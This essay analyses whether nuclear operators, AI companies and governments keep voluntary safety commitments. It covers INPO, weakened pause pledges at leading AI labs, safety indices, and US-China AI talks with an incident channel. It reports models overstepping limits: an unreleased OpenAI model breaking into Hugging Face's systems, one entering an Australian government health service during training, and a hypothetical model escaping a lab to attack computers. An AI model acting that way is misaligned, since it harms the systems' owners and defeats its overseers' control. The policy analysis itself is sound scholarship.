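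The NRC, the federal regulator, can impose much heavier penalties. In 1984, INPO began reporting serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. If a utility does not report a violation of federal rules itself, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it.

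INPO gained much of its authority from the Peach Bottom case. Some members had challenged INPO in its first five years, according to the CSIS presentation, but after Peach Bottom they knew what could follow a bad review. So INPO is weak evidence that companies will keep costly promises without coercion, and better evidence that peers can handle most of the daily oversight when a regulator is ready to act on the worst cases.

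### What AI developers share with nuclear utilities

Four conditions seem to have helped INPO. The industry had few companies, an accident at one hurt them all, inspectors knew the work, and a credible regulator backed them. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), add that regulation limited competition between utilities.

Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but some are Chinese and new ones can appear quickly, so an American club could know its members well and still miss an important developer.

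It is less certain that AI developers would share the blame for one another's accidents. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe, and the public may come to see AI the same way. A serious accident could bring strict rules for every developer, but it could also send customers to a rival with a better reputation, whereas most utilities could not win each other's customers. Nuclear companies also share the cost of an accident. In a blog post, Devanney argues that they created INPO because they realized after Three Mile Island that federal liability law made them one another's insurers. AI developers do not share liability in this way.

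Many of the people who know enough to inspect an AI developer work for its competitors. Nuclear utilities could lend engineers to one another because they used similar reactors and had little to steal, but a visiting engineer from a rival AI company might learn how to train a better model. The oil-spill commission saw a similar problem in offshore drilling, where companies feared that inspections would reveal their technology and that joint safety rules might violate antitrust law. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary", but safety is harder to separate from proprietary technology in AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

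Independent evaluators or government institutes could inspect AI companies without working for a rival, but they would still lack much of what INPO's inspectors have, including decades of operating data and broad agreement about what a well-run plant looks like.

Of these conditions, American AI developers most clearly lack a regulator. A utility can lose its license to run a reactor, but AI developers need no comparable license to train a model. Companies' own safety pledges therefore have much weaker regulatory backing than INPO's grades.

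Peer review can survive competition. US utilities now compete in some places, and INPO reports that they still share safety information, but they had two decades of practice before they began competing. New reactor companies, many of them from Silicon Valley, are a closer match for AI developers because they keep their designs secret and compete for the same investors. Only one of the nine companies in a federal program to test new reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers, according to Camacho. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026), Place says that INPO is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some reactor developers so that they will talk to it.

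These companies may join later. Most have never built a reactor, so they have little operating experience to share. One told Camacho it wanted to know the NRC's rules for small reactors first. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's own safety culture strong. If newcomers stay out while the regulator cuts back, INPO could lose two of the conditions that made it work.

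Nuclear operators also review one another's plants across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which includes Chinese and Russian companies. The reviews continue, but politics has made cooperation harder. Several utilities moved from the association's Moscow center to its Paris center because of the war in Ukraine, and American export controls have restricted what the U.S. Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can share. No world regulator can close a plant that performs badly, so pressure to improve has to come from national regulators. A similar association of American and Chinese AI developers would probably face tighter limits on sharing from the start.

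## The record of AI companies' safety promises

The leading AI developers began making formal safety promises in 2023, without a regulator like the one behind the nuclear industry's inspections. Researchers have since compared some of these promises with the companies' disclosures. These comparisons show whether a company can document what it promised, but rarely whether the promise changed its conduct.

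### What the White House commitments produced

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

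*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments, using evidence from the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 indicators (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four, although it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

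A company that said nothing about an indicator failed it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, because a company might protect its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. But secrecy about weights cannot explain the low overall average, since giving every company full marks on the three affected indicators, out of 30, would raise it only to about 60%. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

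The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Their promises may have led them to do more, or they may already have had safety teams and published their research. The study has no measurements from before July 2023, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did to fulfill it and whether they changed anything because of it, which would at least give researchers claims to test.

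### The promise to publish a safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. The signatories also made the much more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

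METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covered 20 signatories soon after the February deadline. Twelve had published a framework and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by just a few days, so those three do not count as successes for the Seoul promise. Most of the other nine published around the deadline, which suggests that the promise influenced at least the timing.

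Missing the deadline had no formal consequences. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, and the French company Mistral did not have a complete one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for action on the risks of advanced AI.

A company can also have a safety framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more just by matching commitments that at least one competitor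 had already made.

These scores measure the promises in a document, not how well a company keeps them, so a careless company with a thorough framework would outscore a cautious one with a short framework. The standard is also demanding for a young industry. The frameworks' wording is a more serious problem for compliance. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company says when it would pause, nobody can show that it failed to pause when it should have.

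### The retreat from pause pledges

A company that pauses development can lose its lead, and its rivals may build the same model anyway. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors do. The companies' own documents support these claims to different degrees.

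| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors (2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model if its risk stays "critical" despite safeguards (2023) | Require safeguards during development, but allow weaker ones if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection (2025) |
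| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols (2024) | A hold is one possible response (2025); rivals' safeguards count in judging acceptable risk (2026) |
| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Continue only if the risk is within acceptable levels (2026) |

**Anthropic** retreated the furthest. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures cannot keep up. In February 2026 the company replaced this with one list of steps it plans to take whatever others do and another of steps it thinks the whole industry should take. It says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

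Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations but does not promise to.

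Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Finally, some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

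Competition was the other reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy's reasoning is that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

This record offers some support for both schools of compliance. The managerial school would expect problems like unclear thresholds and unavailable safeguards, which better tests and shared research could help with. But companies also fear losing ground to rivals, as the enforcement school would expect, and even perfect tests would not remove that fear.

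Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover. It argued that theft by insiders added little to the risks in question. This may be right, but a company that writes its own rules can always change one it would otherwise break.

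People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The company had always described its Responsible Scaling Policy as open to revision. But in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. If so, outsiders had reason to rely on the policy more than its text justified.

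**OpenAI** made a narrower change. In its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it said it would deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* still requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, but it now lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

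Under its own conditions for using this exception, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The exception resembles reciprocity more than a broken promise. But if every developer adopted the same rule, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company.

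**Google DeepMind** never made a firm promise to pause. In 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would hold deployment or development or "implement additional protocols". Google DeepMind (2025) said only that its response might involve a hold. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It also says that releasing a dangerous model probably adds little risk if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards.

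The 2026 version is stricter in other ways. It tracks some risks at an earlier stage and, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, raises the security standard for models that people could misuse. But the same commentary finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

The case against **Meta** is the weakest. Meta used to say that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now says "Develop with Mitigations" for such a model, but allows development to continue only if the risk is within acceptable levels. Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it is enough that further development could substantially contribute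 to one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous, which is true of the threshold. The main weakening is that the default changed from stopping to continuing under conditions that Meta itself assesses.

Some of these promises weakened as they became more likely to matter. When a dangerous model seemed years away, companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels, where the old safeguards might have been impossible to implement. The enforcement school would expect this when a shallow promise becomes a deep one. But companies may also have learned that rules written for the chatbots of 2023 were poorly designed. Some revisions added burdensome duties, such as Anthropic's requirement for outside reviews of its risk reports in certain cases, so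 the desire to avoid burdens doesn't explain every change.

### A pause that did happen

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work without any agreement from its rivals. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra.

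OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and many tasks involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

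OpenAI's handling of Astra is some of the best evidence that a company will make real sacrifices under a voluntary framework. The framework required stronger safeguards while a critical model was being developed, and OpenAI applied them before it was certain that Astra was one. However, the pause in training was short, and OpenAI alone decided when the work was safe enough to resume. The pause also followed a public failure that could have driven away customers or brought new regulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

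OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the critical thresholds. It had said in 2025 that it expected to do this. Whether the new version keeps a duty to stop will be a better test of the company's commitment than a two-week pause.

### Do bad grades change conduct?

If reputation works as an incentive, a company with a low safety grade should try to improve it. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI safety index since December 2024. For the latest, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available by June 3, 2026.

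| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |

Alibaba Cloud received a D- in the latest edition, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one company's grade improved, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same.

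The grades of the four leading American developers rose at first, but this may have had little to do with the index. The Seoul deadline fell between the first two editions, so Meta, for example, published its first safety framework in that period. The grades have since declined, but the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use in 2026, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

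Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026. The index's reviewers criticized the decision, but the company kept its overall grade, its first place and the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. Because the index compares companies on many things, breaking one important promise may barely affect a company's rank, especially if its rivals are weakening theirs too.

Some companies do seem to care. Five of the nine answered the institute's latest survey, and in Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey takes little effort. The companies with the worst grades cooperated least. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and xAI, which had taken part before, stopped.

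A company is more likely to dismiss a bad grade if it distrusts the graders. Axios notes that the institute has long favored aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several panelists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes developers that release their model weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no full safety framework. The institute also relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies report.

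Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, is another test of whether reputation influences companies. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit information directly, and many disclosed things they had not published before. Public scoring can therefore increase openness, at least when researchers request the information. The later fall is partly due to harder indicators and the addition of less open companies. Even so, the three editions show no sign of lasting pressure toward transparency.

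### What approaching laws added

Legal duties have begun to replace some of these promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

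The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, although xAI's overall grade fell. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the same purpose.

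The laws therefore seem to have prompted at least one company to act when poor grades had not. But like voluntary promises, they have mostly produced more documents. Twelve companies had published frameworks before any American state could fine them. The stronger test is whether a company follows its framework when that is expensive, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

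California's approach may encourage weaker promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Penalties under the Paris Agreement could similarly lead countries to choose easier targets. The European code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must cover. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and Anthropic uses separate documents where the law differs from its voluntary policy. It is uncertain whether a regulator could enforce those extra promises.

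Voluntary promises may still have mattered by making the laws possible. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the ideas behind them helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the laws do require the kind of document that these companies had invented. An unenforced promise can thus become a legal duty, and the compliance scores do not measure that benefit.

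### Offers to slow down together

As companies weakened their promises to pause alone, some became more willing to discuss a joint pause. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute describes the conditions for such a pause as very demanding. Leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

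In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter asking for tools to verify a slowdown, and in September Dario Amodei called for pacing the frontier. These requests are consistent with the companies' revised policies. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, for example, applies only if it has strong evidence of how careful they are. Without a way to check this, the condition might never be met, even if every company wanted to keep its promise.

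A company's offer to stop if everyone else does reveals very little, because the company can make it while expecting that its conditions will never be met. But a company might also sincerely want to pause and fear being exploited, like many players in the public-goods games. It could show that it is sincere by paying for verification, opening its data centers to inspectors, or stating exactly what evidence would make it stop.

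On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about advances in cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in existing systems. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop new attacks. This shows that two close rivals can coordinate quickly on a specific danger. However, the statement did not announce a pause in the research, and the restraint it described required fairly little sacrifice, since neither company had to give up a model or let the other catch up. If *The New York Times* was right that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such work, the restraint was also not purely voluntary.

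## The record of AI agreements between states

Governments have made promises about AI since 2023, often at the same summits where companies signed theirs. Most of these promises are easy to keep, because governments usually agree only to talk, study or report. In several cases it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

### What governments promised at the summits

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to identify the AI risks that concerned them all, study those risks together and develop policies to deal with them. Each country could choose its own policies, and nobody had the job of checking them.

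The summit still led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test AI models, which several other countries then copied. The summit probably sped up the creation of these institutes, though governments that were worried enough to attend might have set them up anyway. Governments also remained free to change course, and the United States broke no promise when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

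At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that came closer to a promise outsiders could check. China did not sign it. The ministers said they intended to work on thresholds at which AI risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds, and the ministers had not arranged any follow-up. Because they had only stated an intention, it is debatable whether anyone broke a commitment.

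About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi built around voluntary initiatives. The number of signatories grew while the safety content shrank, which fits Barrett's trade-off between breadth and depth. But the hosts also moved the subject from catastrophic risks toward economic development, so many of the newcomers may have joined because of the new subject rather than because the agreement was weaker.

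### Company reports, a convention and a scientific panel

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer the same questions in seven areas, from how they identify risks to how they label AI-generated content.

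An OECD analysis later that year covered reports from 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no leading Chinese developer. The largest companies generally described the most thorough testing, and methods for labeling content were less developed. Regulators and customers can compare the reports, but developers write them and nobody audits them. The scheme also has no measurements from before the code existed so, like the White House commitments, it can't show whether companies changed their practices.

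The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written the only binding treaty among these agreements. The United States, Britain and the EU signed its AI convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. Under the convention, a government must make sure that its own use of AI respects human rights, give people a way to seek a remedy for violations, and have an independent body oversee compliance. It has more freedom in how it deals with private companies. It need not apply the treaty to national security, and the treaty does not cover national defense.

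The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025 it still lacked those ratifications. Each party must report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation, and no court can order a party to comply.

This convention therefore resembles the human rights treaties that helped most where citizens could go to court. Its effect may also be hard to measure, because the EU adopted its AI Act before signing.

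In August 2025, the United Nations created a panel of 40 experts, which summarizes research on AI without recommending policies, and a yearly dialogue among governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can require a government to do anything. The United States voted against appointing the panel. Chatham House argues that the UN generally can't override governments on technology, and that its search for consensus risks producing agreements with little content.

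The scientific panel could still make a later agreement easier to sustain by giving governments a shared assessment of the danger. In the race models, the government that worries least about an accident can ruin an agreement for everyone. Chatham House considers a shared assessment a precondition for any agreement. But the panel can only help if the governments that matter believe it, and the American vote suggests that the United States may not.

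### What Washington and Beijing announced

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration.

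Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

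The table compares the American and Chinese accounts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September announcements. The other American statements come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

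| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Not in the September announcement |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on this | Xi called for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |

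The two governments agree about the channel and the dialogue, but only the American side has described a military pledge. China may accept the pledge anyway, since official summaries of leaders' meetings leave a lot out. Bessent said in one sentence that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in another he limited the pledge to major military operations. The second version would allow an armed drone to choose small targets by itself.

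The pledge probably requires little for now. American military policy already calls for human judgment over the use of force, and neither country seems likely to let software start a major operation today. The pledge could require real restraint later, if waiting for a human meant losing a battle. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. An earlier article on China-US Focus warned that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

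The public record leaves unclear whether the November dialogue took place, even though a meeting is about the easiest promise to check. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date by November 17. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still had a caption giving November as the date. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but Xinhua's account does not present their meeting as the promised dialogue.

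### Would either side report an incident?

The incident channel is the most specific part of the September agreement, but much about it is undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The governments also have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

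OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. This might count as a serious incident because an AI system broke into a government computer, or it might not, because the harm was small and neither China nor the Chinese public was involved.

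Governments would sometimes want to use the channel even without a threat of punishment. Suppose an AI model escapes from an American laboratory and begins attacking Chinese computers. If the American government stays silent, there is a 10% chance that China mistakes the incident for a deliberate attack, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. An alert lowers the chance to 2% but reveals embarrassing details, which does 5 units of harm. The alert reduces the expected harm from a mistake by 8 units, more than the 5 it causes, so it is worth sending.

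Suppose instead that the model does its damage inside the laboratory, where China would almost certainly never learn of it. The chance of a misunderstanding is perhaps 1%, so an alert would prevent an expected loss of at most 1 but cause a loss of 5. The American government would stay silent, even though China might have learned something useful from the alert about how models escape. A channel without penalties can therefore work for incidents that the other side would notice anyway, but it is least reliable for those that only one government knows about.

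Some researchers accept this limit. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. It would cover shared dangers such as accidents and stolen models, and leave attacks by states to other channels. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges, so that it would already be working in a crisis.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that China and the United States need to define what counts as a serious risk, agree on deadlines for reporting incidents, and decide what to do when one side fails to report. It does not specify a penalty, but the last point goes further than the official announcements. The commentary also cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said there had been too little time in September to settle such details.

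Older military talks show how such a channel could last and how it could fail. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use as a model the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. But in 2022 China canceled those maritime meetings over an unrelated dispute, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

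AI talks may face the same risk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the 2024 dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw it more as a specialized channel for managing risk. A government that values talks for the sake of the relationship has a reason to suspend them when the relationship worsens, which is also when an unexplained incident would be most dangerous.

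### Chip controls as pressure from outside

The United States puts heavy pressure on China's AI industry, but it doesn't use that pressure to enforce these promises. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and only with a license. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes the meeting did not resolve.

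These controls are coercive, but they are not enforcement, because they do not respond to a broken commitment. China would face the same restrictions even if it reported every AI incident within an hour, so the controls give it no reason to report incidents. To work as enforcement, they would have to loosen when China complied and tighten when it didn't. Bessent described their purpose as preserving an American lead, which he called the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

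The controls may also become less useful in negotiations. Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200 because China is trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. China can apply pressure too. It restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The new restrictions did not stop the two leaders from meeting or discussing AI. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the two countries can cooperate on safety while competing over chips. It may also mean that the AI promises required so little of either country that neither saw any point in withdrawing them.

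The American government has shown little interest in deeper promises. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A state can promise to limit its companies only if it is prepared to regulate them, so this reluctance makes most of the deeper agreements researchers have proposed unlikely for now.

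Xi has sounded more favorable, urging AI safeguards at the same White House summit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But Chatham House argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which some forms of verification would need. If both judgments are right, the United States objects to the limits themselves, while China objects to some of the inspections that would verify them.

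### Who lacks the capacity to comply?

The managerial school would look for governments that want to keep their promises but can't, and several programs aim to help such governments. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution that called for closing gaps between rich and poor countries, and a few months later it adopted a Chinese one on building AI capacity in developing countries. The UN Secretary-General has since asked for a $3 billion fund. China offers training to officials from developing countries, while the United States promotes exports of complete packages of American AI technology.

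In July 2025 China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) sketches how it might work. Rich members would pay into a fund for transferring technology, and members would share a pool of computing power. The organization would also set safety standards and monitor compliance.

Such benefits could attract many countries. Most developing countries have no frontier AI, and Chatham House finds that many care more about access to the technology than about regulating it. But help encourages countries to comply only if receiving it depends on complying. Donors tied payments for closing Russia's CFC plants to its progress and data reporting, whereas most AI training and exports come without any safety condition.

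Völkerrechtsblog cites civil aviation as evidence that transparency can be enough. A country that departs from an international aviation standard only has to notify the UN's aviation agency, and almost every country has adopted the standards. But this argument leaves out some of the pressure on countries to comply. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding routes if the country supervises them badly. A poor country that wants flights to Paris or New York therefore has a strong reason to follow the rules, whatever its peers think.

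The United States and China have the money and skill to build frontier AI, but their governments may lack the capacity to oversee it. Chatham House finds that regulators generally don't have the computers, experts or legal powers to test companies' models independently. When Britain created its AI Safety Institute, it committed £100 million over two years, less than the largest private laboratories spend in a week. A government that depends on what companies choose to disclose might fail to report an incident because it never heard about it.

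Incapacity could explain some breaches by leading AI states as well as by followers, but the remedies differ. A small country may need foreign money and training before it can supervise AI companies. The United States could hire engineers and require companies to report serious incidents whenever it chose to. If it chose not to and repeatedly missed incidents, the breaches would result from its priorities, and foreign help would not prevent them. China's government has more power over its companies, so it would have a harder time claiming ignorance.

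### What a breach would look like

| Agreement | What would count as a breach | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | A government drops all work on AI risks | Yes, but almost any policy would satisfy the text |
| Hiroshima Process | A company reports a safety test that it never ran | Rarely, unless an employee reveals it |
| Council of Europe convention | A party has no oversight body, or gives victims no remedy | Easily for a missing body, less so for abuses kept secret on grounds of national security |
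| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing, because governments accepted no duty to change their conduct | Does not apply |
| US-China dialogue | The November session does not take place | Yes, if the governments publish their meetings |
| US-China incident channel | A government hides a serious incident | Only if the incident leaks or crosses the border, and the two sides still have to define "serious" |
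| Military pledge described by Bessent | AI launches a major operation without human involvement | Hardly, because an attack looks the same from outside whoever ordered it |

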